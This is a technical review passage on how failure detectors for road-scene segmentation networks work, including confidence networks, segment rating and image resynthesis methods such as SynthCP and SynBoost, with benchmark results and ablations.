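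The true class is unknown on the road, so a second network, ConfidNet, estimates this probability from the segmentation network's internal features. Corbière and colleagues first froze the segmentation network and trained ConfidNet to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the real value. They then fine-tuned a copy of the feature-extracting layers for the confidence task and left the original unchanged so that the predicted labels would stay the same. On CamVid, a small dataset of road scenes, ConfidNet reached an AUPR-Error of 50.5%, compared with 48.5% for softmax and 49.4% for dropout, which is a modest improvement for a method that needs another network.

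ConfidNet is trained on the same images as the segmentation network, which gets most of them right, so it has few errors to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried training it on a held-out 10% of the data instead, but the results mostly got worse. On handwritten digits, which their classifier read with over 97% accuracy, AUPR-Error fell from 57.3% to 33.4% because the small held-out set contained no more errors than the large training set. On CamVid, where every pixel is an example, AUPR-Error hardly changed (50.3% and 50.2%).

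The choice of target helps more. When ConfidNet was trained to predict only whether the model's label was right or wrong, it reached 49.0% on CamVid, barely above softmax. Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), attributes the advantage of the true class probability to its finer detail, which matters most when errors are scarce. For example, a right-or-wrong target treats a pixel labelled correctly with a probability of 0.55 as a success, whereas the true class probability lets the second network learn that the pixel was close to being mislabelled.

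Later tests of the method gave conflicting results. For ordinary errors on CamVid, Besnier and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.6% for ConfidNet and 84.4% for softmax. On Cityscapes, Xia and colleagues found that the true class probability performed worse than softmax on both networks they tried. They suspect that it is hard to fit for every pixel of a large image. The number of errors available may also have affected the results, but neither test isolates its effect.

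Xia and colleagues used cross-validation to collect more errors from the same data. They split the training images into four parts, trained a segmentation model on three of them, collected its mistakes on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been held out. Every training image then yields mistakes from a model that was not trained on it. However, these four models have less training data than the one that will run in the vehicle, so their mistakes may be more numerous and somewhat different.

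*FSNet* (2021) trains the segmentation network and the detector together. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a detector that alters the main model also alters the errors it is tested on, and that a worse model may make mistakes that are easier to catch. *FSNet*'s evaluation therefore also compares the jointly trained network's segmentation accuracy with that of a separately trained network.

Recent error-predicting networks differ from earlier ones more in their inputs than in where their training errors come from. *MetaErr* (2026) trains its second model on a held-out set to predict the IoU of a segmentation from the image alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling* (2025) predicts the quality of skin and liver segmentations from the predicted mask and an uncertainty map. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) predicts failures from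 a representation of concepts inside the segmentation network and shows which concepts contributed to the predicted failure. It takes its failures from the segmentation model's training and validation sets, so failures to learn from are still scarce.

### Provoking the failures

Besnier and colleagues dealt with the shortage by making the segmentation network fail. Their detector, ObsNet, is a second network of about the same size that receives the image, the segmentation output and several layers of internal features. It learns to predict, for each pixel, whether the label is wrong. During its training, they disturb a randomly shaped patch of each image:

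x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L) · Ω.

Here x is the image, ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the segmentation worse, ε is a small step, and Ω is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The change is faint, but the network mislabels the patch. The attacks supply as many errors as are needed to train the error-predicting network, however accurate the segmentation network is. The segmentation network stays frozen, so this training does not affect it. When Besnier and colleagues trained the segmentation network itself on the attacked images, its mIoU on their version of CamVid fell from 49.6% to 41.6%.

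The provoked errors raised the AUROC on all three test sets, from 89.1% to 90.9% on CamVid images with pasted-in animals, from 89.7% to 92.7% on the simulated scenes of StreetHazards, and from 81.7% to 82.8% on BDD-Anomaly, a set of real photographs with motorcycles and trains as the unknown objects. Attacking randomly shaped patches worked slightly better than attacking the whole image, perhaps because the patches look more like objects. Access to the segmentation network's internal features mattered far more. Removing it, with no attacks used, lowered the AUROC on CamVid from 89.1% to 74.4%.

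ObsNet beat Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes by less than one percentage point on each test set, and by the least on the real photographs. Its practical advantage is speed, as it ran 21 times faster. It beat softmax by more, from 2.7 points on BDD-Anomaly to 11.9 on StreetHazards. It was also the best of the ten methods tested on ordinary CamVid errors, with an AUROC of 90.3%, so training on artificial failures carried over to natural ones. ObsNet roughly doubles the computation per image, which Besnier and colleagues acknowledge is not ideal for a vehicle.

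*Evolving Error States* (2026), on ultrasound images of lesions, creates failures by damaging the mask instead of the image. It aims to repair bad segmentations, so it must first find the wrong regions. Because severe failures were sparse in the training data, the method repeats the badly segmented examples. It also replaces 55% of the predicted masks with deliberately damaged copies of the correct mask, in which lesions are missed almost entirely, drawn too small, drawn too large, or given a ragged outline. This controls the kinds of error the second network is trained on, but that network may learn the designer's idea of a mistake, whereas ObsNet's attacks at least exploit weaknesses of the actual segmentation network.

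### Rating whole segments

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) worked around the shortage differently in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*. Their method, MetaSeg, rates segments, which are connected regions that the model has assigned to the same class. A segment counts as false if it overlaps no true region of its class, as when the model labels a small patch of wall "person".

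For each segment, MetaSeg computes 15 numbers from the segmentation output. These include the segment's size and its average entropy. They also include the average of

D = 1 − p(first) + p(second),

where p(first) and p(second) are the two largest softmax values at a pixel, so that D approaches 1 when two classes are nearly tied. MetaSeg averages both measures separately over the interior and the boundary, because pixels on a boundary are almost always uncertain and would drown out a doubtful interior. A logistic regression then combines these numbers with the average class probabilities to estimate whether the segment is false.

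A strong segmentation network with an mIoU of 79.7% produced 45,194 segments on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, and 11,331 of them were false. Counting errors by segment therefore gives thousands of errors from a few hundred images, which is plenty for logistic regression because it has so few parameters. The regression was trained on half of the segments and tested on the other half. Its AUROC was 87.7%, compared with 77.9% for average entropy alone, a far larger gain than ConfidNet achieved over softmax.

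Rottmann and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker network, whose mIoU was 61.9%. MetaSeg caught about 85% of the weak network's false segments but only 60% of the strong network's (6,851 found and 4,480 missed). The AUROC was nearly the same for both, so the regression ranked the segments about equally well. But with fewer false examples from the strong network, it was more likely to classify a segment as correct. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch many of the missed segments but also raise more false alarms.

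*Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends MetaSeg with a network that also uses information from neighbouring segments. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harder test. Kang, Zhang and colleagues fitted an adapted MetaSeg to 300 Cityscapes images, then applied it to three segmentation networks on other Cityscapes images and on ACDC's images of fog, night, rain and snow. For DeepLabV3, the AUROC fell from 84.2% on Cityscapes to about 71% on ACDC. It also fell for the other two networks.

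Kang and colleagues then discarded the most suspicious tenth of the segments in each image and counted the false ones among the rest. For DeepLabV3, 24.7% of the remaining segments were false on Cityscapes and over 57% on ACDC. No detector could have fixed the ACDC output by removing a tenth of the segments when more than half were false, so the ACDC figure mostly reflects how badly the segmentation had failed. In such weather, an alarm for the whole image would be more useful than a list of doubtful segments.

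MetaSeg also did no better at this task than a second logistic regression, which used each segment's size, shape, probabilities and predicted class. The second regression left fewer false segments in ten of twelve comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive. Because the two methods are similar, the result is evidence against MetaSeg's choice of measurements, not against rating segments in general. On the Cityscapes images, more flexible models trained on the second regression's inputs predicted failures even better.

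Every method of this kind can rate only the segments that the model has predicted, so Kang and colleagues exclude missed objects from their count. If the model labels a fallen box as road, the box becomes a small part of an otherwise correct road segment, and the method has no separate segment to flag.

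## How does rebuilding the image from its labels expose errors?

A confidence score comes from the same network that made the mistake, so it misses mistakes made with high confidence. Resynthesis also uses the camera image to check the labels. A generator network produces a new street scene from the predicted label map alone, and a second step compares that scene with the photograph. The two should look different where the labels are wrong. Detectors of this kind beat simple confidence scores in several tests. It is less clear how much the generated image contributes, because a network that receives only the photograph and the labels often does almost as well.

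### From labels to a new image

Suppose the segmentation model labels the person at the kerb in the earlier street photograph as "pole" and the fallen box as "road". The label map then contains a person-shaped patch of "pole", and an unbroken stretch of "road" where the box is.

The generator receives only this map. It has learned from about 3,000 labelled street scenes what each class usually looks like, so it fills the person-shaped patch with something like grey metal and the place where the box was with plain asphalt. It cannot reproduce the box because the label map doesn't show it.

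The next step compares the photograph with the generated scene. It should give high error scores where the photograph shows a face and a coat but the generated scene shows metal, and where the photograph shows cardboard but the generated scene shows asphalt. It should give a correctly labelled car a low score, since both images show a car there.

Xia and colleagues arrived at this idea by reversing a common test. Researchers often judge an image generator by running a segmentation network on its output and checking whether the network recovers the labels. The reversed test assumes that an image generated from the correct labels should resemble the original.

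An older approach rebuilds the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then decompresses it, in the hope that it will reproduce unfamiliar objects badly. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) found that autoencoders tend to return a lower-quality copy of the whole image, whatever it contains. A label map keeps only classes and outlines, so a generator that rebuilds the image from it can't copy an unknown object's appearance. But the generator also has to guess the colour and texture of everything the model labelled correctly.

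### Why subtracting the images fails

Suppose the photograph contains a red car with colour values of (200, 30, 30), and the generator makes it white, with values of (220, 220, 220). The differences in red, green and blue add up to 20 + 190 + 190 = 400. If the cardboard box is (150, 120, 90) and the generated asphalt is (100, 100, 100), the differences add up to 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. Subtraction would therefore give the correctly labelled car five times the error score of the missing box.

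In *This is not what I imagined*, Haldimann, Blum and colleagues (2019) replaced subtraction with a network that learns which differences matter. They cut the images into patches and trained the network on groups of three: a real patch, the generated patch from the same place, and a generated patch from another scene. The network learned to give the real patch and its matching generated patch a low dissimilarity score, and the real patch and the one from another scene a high score. To make sure the mismatched patches differed, they used a patch from another scene only if enough of its pixels belonged to different classes from those in the real patch.

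Haldimann and colleagues tested the method on 100 Mapillary Vistas images that contained boats or snow, and counted both wrong labels and unknown classes as positives. The best version reached an AUROC of 54.7%, little better than guessing, while softmax entropy reached 72.6%. They partly blame the poor result on their generator, which produced low-resolution images and had not fully converged in training. The comparison network also raised an alarm at any slight difference in brightness between the original and rebuilt images, even when their content matched.

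They also tried reusing the discriminator, the network trained alongside the generator to distinguish real images from generated ones. It scored 46.2%. This is not very surprising, since every pair in this task consists of one real and one generated image, and the discriminator had learned to detect that difference.

### Training on swapped labels

Lis and colleagues trained their comparison network, which they call a discrepancy network, on artificial labelling errors. They took the hand-drawn labels of Cityscapes images and changed the class of randomly chosen objects. The generator then produced a scene from the altered labels. If a car was relabelled as vegetation, for example, the generator might draw a car-shaped bush, and the discrepancy network was trained to mark the car's pixels.

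The unaltered cars are also rebuilt in the wrong colours, but their target score is zero. This encourages the network to ignore colour and detect differences in the kind of object. Training requires no examples of unknown objects, which is useful because nobody can list everything that might end up on a road.

The discrepancy network takes the photograph, the generated image and the label map as inputs. A pretrained image network extracts features from both images at four levels of detail, and a smaller network does the same for the labels. At each level, the discrepancy network merges the three sets of features and measures how well the features of the two images agree at each position. A decoder then turns the results into an image-sized map of scores.

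Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, point out that swapped labels imitate only failures where a whole object gets one wrong class. A segmentation model may instead split a dog into patches of person, vegetation and terrain, or blend a box into the road. The generator turns such a mix of classes into a messy patch that is hard to compare with the original image, so their detector adds uncertainty scores to the comparison.

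Lis and colleagues tested the detector on LostAndFound and on 60 images they collected online, which show animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment on or near roads. They used two segmentation networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent, counting pixels of unexpected objects as positives. The last column shows results from Monte Carlo dropout for Bayesian SegNet and from an ensemble of four networks for PSPNet.

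| Test images | Segmentation network | Full detector | No generated image | No labels | Dropout or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, whole scene | Bayesian SegNet | 82 | 77 | 76 | 67 |
| LostAndFound, whole scene | PSPNet | 82 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| LostAndFound, road only | Bayesian SegNet | 92 | 82 | 85 | 70 |
| LostAndFound, road only | PSPNet | 93 | 83 | 86 | 57 |
| 60 collected images | Bayesian SegNet | 79 | 78 | 78 | 70 |
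| 60 collected images | PSPNet | 83 | 78 | 80 | 67 |

The full detector beat dropout and the ensemble in every row. The generated image added ten points when the test covered only the road, but one to five points otherwise. The road may be the easiest case because the generator only has to produce a plain surface, and a real object stands out against it.

The detector also worked better in new places than a small autoencoder trained on patches of road texture. The autoencoder reached 86% on the roads of LostAndFound but only 59% on the collected images, where the road surfaces look quite different from those in Cityscapes.

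To measure how much the artificial training errors had hurt performance, Lis and colleagues retrained the network on real unexpected objects from LostAndFound, using PSPNet's labels. The full detector's AUROC rose from 82% to 94%. It rose from 79% to 93% without the generated image and from 76% to 96%, the best result, without the labels. With realistic training errors, the generated image therefore made almost no difference to a detector that already had the photograph and the labels. However, the training and test images came from the same dataset, and training this way requires examples of unknown objects, which the original method did not need.

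The label swaps affected only foreground objects, so the detector could have learned to flag every foreground object. Lis and colleagues show one street scene where this did not happen. Bayesian SegNet mislabelled some of the people in the scene, and the detector flagged the mistake. When PSPNet labelled the people correctly, the detector did not flag them. The example also shows that the method can catch mistakes on known classes, though the group measured its performance only on unexpected objects.

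### When the whole label map is wrong

Comparing the rebuilt image with the original is much easier when the segmentation is wrong everywhere. Lis and colleagues tested this case with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that the network outputs a label map chosen by the attacker. The image rebuilt from those labels looks nothing like the photograph, so they replaced the discrepancy network with a simple measure of how much edge directions differ between the two images, followed by logistic regression.

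This reached an AUROC between 90% and 100% in all sixteen combinations of dataset, segmentation network, attack and target. An existing defence did about as well, but it had to compare 50 pairs of overlapping patches, whereas resynthesis needs one pass through each network. An attacker would also find the simple measure harder to fool than a second neural network.

Small objects are much harder to detect. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) later ran the discrepancy network on their benchmark, with unknown objects as positives. It reached an AUPR of 52.3% on the 100 images of the anomaly track, compared with 28.0% for the maximum softmax probability. On the obstacle track, the figures were 37.2% and 15.7%.

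The detector's results look worse when counted by object. Even under a lenient rule for what counts as found, it missed 95 of the 262 objects on the anomaly track and flagged 1,187 false regions. That is about twelve per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one. On the obstacle track, where most objects are much smaller, it missed 286 of 388. By then, another detector, trained on objects standing in for unknown ones, had reached an AUPR of about 85% on both tracks.

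### How SynthCP predicts errors

Xia and colleagues used the same idea to look for wrong labels in general. Their system is called SynthCP, short for "synthesize then compare". Its generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a label map y into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph matching that map. Their contest is

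min over G, max over D: E[log D(y, x)] + E[log(1 − D(y, G(y)))],

where x is the real photograph that belongs to y, and E is the average over the training data. The discriminator raises the total by giving real photographs a high probability and generated images a low one. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator accepts. The word "conditional" refers to the label map that both networks receive. A realistic tree is no use to the generator if the map has a car in that place, because the discriminator can learn to reject the mismatch.

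The generator stays fixed after training. At run time, it takes the predicted label map ŷ and produces the image x̂ = G(ŷ). It was trained on hand-drawn label maps, which don't contain the odd shapes found in bad predictions.

The comparison network has two branches with identical weights. One branch receives the photograph together with the predicted labels, and the other receives the generated image together with the same labels. Two output layers, or heads, use the results from both branches. One head predicts the IoU of each class, and the other produces the error map. The loss adds up the mistakes of both:

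loss = (1/L) Σ |IoU(l) − predicted IoU(l)| + (1/N) Σ H(i),

where L is the number of classes, N is the number of pixels, and H(i) is the cross-entropy at pixel i. The cross-entropy is −log s if the label is wrong and −log(1 − s) if it is right, where s is the error score the network gave that pixel.

Suppose the mislabelled person is the only person in the photograph. The true IoU for the person class is 0, because the model marked none of the person's pixels correctly. If the network predicts an IoU of 0.2, it adds 0.2/19, or about 0.01, to the loss. In the error map, a score of 0.9 on one of the person's pixels adds 0.11 to the loss before averaging, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training therefore corrects the network most strongly when it gives a mislabelled pixel a score near 0.

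The comparison network learns from real mistakes rather than swapped labels. Xia and colleagues collected these mistakes from the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, using the four-fold procedure described earlier. They include whole objects with the wrong class, ragged borders and half-missed shapes.

### How much the generated image adds

Xia and colleagues isolated the effect of the generated image by comparing their method with Direct Prediction, which uses the same network and training but receives only the photograph and the predicted labels. The table gives their results on Cityscapes for two segmentation networks, with wrongly labelled pixels as positives. They trained the two heads separately for the results marked "separate" and together for those marked "joint".

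| Detector | FCN-8 AUPR-Error | FCN-8 FPR95 | Deeplab-v2 AUPR-Error | Deeplab-v2 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 50.3 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 24.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.2 | 25.2 | 47.9 | 24.7 |
| Direct Prediction | 52.2 | 22.3 | 48.8 | 21.6 |
| SynthCP, separate | 54.1 | 22.5 | 48.8 | 22.2 |
| SynthCP, joint | 55.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 21.7 |

With FCN-8, SynthCP beat softmax by 5.2 points, 3.4 of which came from the generated image. With Deeplab-v2, the gain was 1.5 points, including 1.2 from the generated image.

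Even the 1.2-point difference is uncertain. SynthCP with separately trained heads scored 48.79% on Deeplab-v2 and Direct Prediction scored 48.76%, so the generated image added 0.03 points. The paper doesn't make clear whether Xia and colleagues trained Direct Prediction's heads together, so we can't tell which SynthCP result is the fair comparison. They also report no range over repeated training runs, and differences this small could easily come from chance.

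The false-alarm rate (FPR95) was slightly worse with the generated image on both networks. Xia and colleagues suspect that the generator draws some correctly labelled regions badly, and the comparison network then flags them as errors.

The predictions of class IoU follow a similar pattern. With FCN-8, the average error was 12.7 percentage points for the jointly trained SynthCP and 13.3 for Direct Prediction. With Deeplab-v2, the errors were 13.7 and 14.5. If the true IoU of a class is 0.73, a typical prediction from either detector might be 0.60 or 0.86, so the detectors can identify a class that has failed badly but can do little more.

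The generated image helped most on a medical task, in which Xia and colleagues predicted how well a network had outlined pancreatic tumours in 81 scans. They measured this with the Dice coefficient, an overlap score similar to IoU. Direct Prediction was off by 23.2 points on average, and SynthCP by 18.1. Another method, which learns the typical shapes of tumours, was off by 18.6, and combining it with SynthCP lowered the error to 15.2. The two methods evidently catch partly different mistakes, since the shape-based method checks the shape of the outline and SynthCP checks whether the outline fits the image.

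SynthCP also transferred well from one segmentation network to another. A detector trained on Deeplab-v2's mistakes reached an AUPR-Error of 53.1% on FCN-8, 2.4 points below the detector trained on FCN-8's own mistakes. This is useful for engineering teams that often update their segmentation model.

SynthCP did less well on datasets it had not been trained on. *FSNet* reports a test in which all the detectors were trained on Cityscapes and then tested on BDD100K and Mapillary images. With FCN-8 as the segmentation model, SynthCP beat softmax by 2.4 points on BDD100K and by less than half a point on Mapillary. With Deeplab-v2, it scored 1.5 points higher than softmax on Mapillary but 1.1 points lower on BDD100K. The generated image did help on Mapillary, where SynthCP scored 3.1 and 5.7 points higher with the two segmentation models than Direct Prediction, which doesn't use a generated image.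 But Direct Prediction scored below softmax there, so most of that gain only brought SynthCP level with softmax.

*FSNet*'s detector uses the segmentation network's logits and internal features instead of a generated image. On Cityscapes, it reached an AUPR-Error of 67.8% with FCN-8 and 57.8% with Deeplab-v2, compared with 55.5% and 50.0% for SynthCP. It still outperformed SynthCP when it no longer received the photograph directly, scoring 60.0% and 52.2%. Part of the advantage could come from joint training, which lets the detector learn from every training image, but it still scored 65.5% and 50.6% with only a fifth of the images. Access to the segmentation network's internals therefore seems more useful than a generated image, which agrees with what Besnier and colleagues found for ObsNet.

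All of these Cityscapes figures come from weak segmentation networks. *FSNet* puts their mIoU at about 30% for FCN-8 and 33% for Deeplab-v2, whereas good networks reached about 80% on the same dataset. The weak networks make many large mistakes, which should be the easiest to see in a generated scene. The results do not show how well SynthCP would find the rarer and subtler errors of a strong network.

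### Unknown objects and the softmax filter

For unknown objects, SynthCP uses the same kind of generator but no trained comparison network. It runs the segmentation model on both the photograph and the generated image, and takes the list of numbers, f, that the model's last layer produces at each pixel. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two lists,

score = 1 − f(x)·f(x̂) / (|f(x)| |f(x̂)|),

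which depends on the direction of each list and not on its length. If the lists are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. If they are (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 1. These numbers are closer to the content of the scene than raw colours are, so a red car and a white car should score much lower than a box and a patch of asphalt.

The weakness is that the numbers come from the model being checked. If the model confidently treats the box as road, its last layer probably represents the box much like road, so the distance will be small. A separate image network, like the one Lis and colleagues used, has less of this problem.

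Xia and colleagues also found that the generator's flaws made known objects look anomalous, so they added a filter. Where the model's maximum softmax probability p exceeds 0.999, the filter replaces the cosine distance with 1 − p, which gives these high-confidence pixels a score below 0.001.

The results on StreetHazards show how much the method depends on this filter. The positives are the pixels of unknown objects.

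| Detector | AUPR | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.2 | 91.7 | 66.1 |
| Maximum softmax | 6.6 | 33.7 | 87.7 |
| Maximum softmax, smoothed | 6.5 | 29.9 | 88.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.5 | 79.4 | 69.9 |
| SynthCP without the filter | 8.1 | 46.0 | 81.9 |
| SynthCP with the filter | 9.3 | 28.4 | 88.5 |

Without the filter, FPR95 rises from 28.4% to 46.0%, much worse than softmax alone. The AUPR stays above that of softmax, so the comparison picks out some objects that softmax misses, but it also raises too many false alarms. Combining the two works better than using either alone, but the filter also hides the most dangerous mistakes, the confident ones. If the model labels the box as road with a probability of 0.9995, the score is 0.0005 however different the two images look.

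The SynthCP abstract reports a 20% AUPR improvement on StreetHazards, which is probably a relative gain over dropout. It cannot be in percentage points, because SynthCP's AUPR is only 9.3%. SynthCP gained 1.8 points over dropout (24% in relative terms) and 2.8 points over smoothed softmax (43%). The 6% improvement reported for Cityscapes is closer to a difference in points (5.2 over softmax and 6.3 over dropout), so the two figures are not comparable.

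SynthCP's advantage mostly disappeared in a later test with a strong segmentation network. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) ran the published SynthCP code with a network that reached an mIoU of 80.3%. On 100 real photographs of lost cargo, SynthCP's AUPR was 6.5%, compared with 6.0% for the maximum softmax probability and 18.8% for the maximum logit, which needs no second network. On the 60 images collected by Lis and colleagues, SynthCP reached 24.9% and the maximum logit 24.4%. Generating and comparing the second image more than doubled the running time.

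### When the comparison misleads

Xia and colleagues base SynthCP on the stated assumption that the more similar the generated image is to the photograph, the more similar the predicted labels are to the true ones. But the generated image can resemble the photograph when the labels are wrong, or differ from it when they are right.

A detector may flag a correct label if the generated image looks different from the photograph. For example, a segmentation model may correctly label a puddle as road when the puddle reflects the sky and shop windows. If most of the road in the training images was dry, the generator produces dry asphalt where the photograph shows clouds and glass. Lis and colleagues found real cases of this kind, in which their detector flagged an unusual-looking fence and a dark sky although the segmentation model had been trained on both classes.

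Comparing the rebuilt image with the original can miss an error when the mislabelled object looks like the class it was assigned. If a thick sheet of grey insulation board, about the same shade as the asphalt, lies in the lane and the model labels it as road, the generator produces asphalt and the two images match almost perfectly. A better generator would not help, because asphalt is the right thing to draw for that label. The same can happen with classes the model knows. If it labels an asphalt pavement as road, the generated road looks much like the real pavement, and the vehicle may treat a place where people walk as drivable.

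The discrepancy network also missed animals that the segmentation model had labelled as people, and a load of hay labelled as vegetation. Unlike the insulation board, these obstacles appear in the label map, though with the wrong labels. Lis and colleagues note that the vehicle would therefore still detect them.

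## What did later image-generating detectors fix, and what did they not?

Detectors that rebuild an image improved a great deal after 2019. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best one reached an AUPR of 81.5%, compared with 37.7% for the original resynthesis detector. Later detectors work on more kinds of road surface and raise fewer false alarms, though several still do badly on small, distant objects. It is less clear that the improvement came from the generated image, because where researchers tested the parts separately, much of the gain came from better training examples, uncertainty scores and comparisons between features.

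### Adding uncertainty to the comparison

The generator draws a mess where the segmentation model splits an unknown object into several classes, but the model is usually unsure about such a region, so its softmax entropy is high there. When the model instead confidently labels a whole bird as a person, or a box as road, the entropy is low but the generated scene differs clearly from the photograph. Di Biase and colleagues built their detector, SynBoost, to use both the entropy and this difference.

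SynBoost gives its comparison network three extra maps. Two of them measure the segmentation model's doubt: the entropy, and the gap between the two largest softmax values that MetaSeg also uses. The other is the perceptual difference between the photograph x and the generated image r. An image network pretrained on everyday objects extracts features from both, and SynBoost adds up the differences at each pixel:

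V(x, r) = Σ (1/M(i)) · |F(i)(x) − F(i)(r)|,

where F(i) is the list of features from layer i, M(i) is the number of values in that layer, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. These features depend more on shape and content than on colour. SynBoost's final score is a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the three maps.

Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training examples. Cityscapes marks some regions as "void" because they fit none of its classes, and SynBoost is trained to treat the objects in them as anomalies. The segmentation model's real predictions in these regions include jumbled and blended labels, which swapping labels cannot reproduce. Unlike the original detector, SynBoost therefore needs examples of unknown objects for training.

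The table shows the effect of each addition on validation images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, another benchmark of lost cargo. The figures are mean percentages over five training runs, with standard deviations. The baseline is the original method, rebuilt with SynBoost's segmentation model and generator.

| Version | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original resynthesis, rebuilt | 6 ± 1 | 48 ± 12 |
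| SynBoost without void examples or extra maps | 15 ± 5 | 63 ± 12 |
| With void examples | 39 ± 9 | 64 ± 10 |
| With void examples and extra maps | 58 ± 9 | 66 ± 8 |
| Full SynBoost, including the final average | 55 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 |

The void examples and the maps account for most of the rise in AUPR, and the final average accounts for the drop in false alarms. Every version tested uses a generated image, so the test does not show how well SynBoost would do without one. One of the maps, the perceptual difference, also depends on that image, so part of the gain from the maps may too.

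### Rebuilding only the road

Generating an image of the whole street is unnecessarily hard if the vehicle only has to know what is lying on the road. Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021) mention in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* that they could not get SynthCP to beat a plain segmentation baseline when they trained it on real photographs. Their detector, JSRNet, reconstructs only the road surface.

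JSRNet takes features from inside the segmentation network, compresses them to four numbers per position, and decodes these into an image. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it is trained to rebuild the road well and everything else badly. Its loss uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small windows rather than single pixels. Apart from a small tolerance, the loss is 1 − SSIM on the road and SSIM elsewhere. A small network then combines the reconstruction error with the segmentation model's logits to classify each pixel as road or anomaly. To imitate obstacles during training, Vojir and colleagues pasted random polygons onto the road, filled with a plain colour or a piece of scenery.

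JSRNet reached an average AUPR of 82.9% over four test sets, but only 60.9% without the pasted polygons. In another test, Vojir and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss, so the rebuilt image no longer had to look like a road, and trained the detector only to separate road from anomalies. The AUPR was still 79.1%. The reconstruction loss therefore added 3.8 points, compared with 22 for the polygons.

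On the obstacle track, JSRNet reached 28.1%, below the original resynthesis detector. That track includes many road surfaces, but JSRNet had learned what a road looks like from Cityscapes. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) attributes the low score to JSRNet's narrow bottleneck, which cannot represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. When Vojíř and Matas added varied roads from BDD100K to the training data, JSRNet's AUPR on an enlarged set of obstacle images fell from 56.2% to 52.2%.

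Their successor to JSRNet, DaCUP, replaces the bottleneck with a learned embedding, a list of numbers for each position in the image. Training pulls road positions together and pushes other things away. For a road position a, another road position p and a non-road position n, the main part of the loss is

max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once n is farther from a than p is by at least m. This doesn't require all road surfaces to look alike, and the extra BDD100K images now helped, raising the AUPR from 48.4% to 78.5%.

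DaCUP also averages the embeddings of everything that looks like road in the current image and measures how far the embedding at each position is from that average. Cobblestones the detector has never seen still resemble one another, so their embeddings are close to the average, while the embedding of a box lying on them is farther away.

DaCUP's last addition is an inpainting step that deals with false alarms. It cuts out each suspicious region and has a network fill the hole based on the surrounding image. If the filled-in region resembles the original, the alarm was probably false. For example, the network can continue a worn lane marking from the paint on either side of the hole, but nothing around a fallen box indicates that a box was there.

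Vojíř and Matas added these parts to JSRNet one at a time. On the enlarged obstacle set, AUPR rose from 61.3% to 63.0% with the embeddings, then to 80.5% with the distances and 86.1% with inpainting. FPR95 fell from 10.0% to 1.5% overall. The largest AUPR gain came from the distances, which compare embeddings within one photograph and require no further image generation.

Inpainting can also make detection worse. Vojíř and Matas tried DaCUP on a boat, with water and sky as the known classes, and retrained everything except the inpainting network. Within 15 metres of the boat, inpainting lowered the F1 score for obstacles from 86.0% to 73.6%, because the network generated objects on the water that weren't there.

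### Erasing the road piece by piece

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) bases its detector entirely on inpainting. The detector slides a window along the road, erases a square of 200 by 200 pixels, and fills it in using the surrounding 400 by 400. If part of an obstacle sticks out of the square, the inpainting network may redraw the rest. The squares therefore overlap heavily, so that at least one is likely to cover the whole obstacle, and the detector blends the results. A discrepancy network then compares the original photograph with the inpainted one. This network was trained on Cityscapes images with small cut-outs of people, vehicles and traffic signs pasted onto the road.

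Inpainting has an advantage over generating the road from labels because it can continue gravel or snow from the edges of the erased region. A label-based generator trained on Cityscapes draws Cityscapes-style asphalt on every road.

Lis and colleagues then replaced the emptied road with other images and retrained the discrepancy network each time. The table gives the AUPR in percent, with obstacle pixels as positives.

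| Image compared with the photograph | LostAndFound | Obstacle track, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainted road | 82.3 | 91.0 |
| A second copy of the photograph | 81.9 | 89.9 |
| Blurred photograph | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Scene generated from the labels | 65.0 | 83.7 |

The evidence that inpainting matters is weak, although Lis and colleagues read it as confirmation. On LostAndFound, giving the network the same photograph twice, with no inpainted version, lowered performance by only 0.4 points, and the component-level F1 score rose slightly, from 54.0% to 54.6%. Inpainting helped more on the obstacle track, where F1 was 60.0% with it and 54.7% without, but that validation set has only 30 images. Replacing the discrepancy network with simple image subtraction lowered the AUPR to below 20% on both sets. Most of the method's performance seems to come from the discrepancy network, which has learned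 what foreign objects on a road look like.

The bottom row is stronger evidence against resynthesis. Comparing the photograph with a scene drawn from the labels worked much worse than comparing the photograph with itself. A poor reconstruction can apparently cause errors in the comparison network rather than merely fail to help it.

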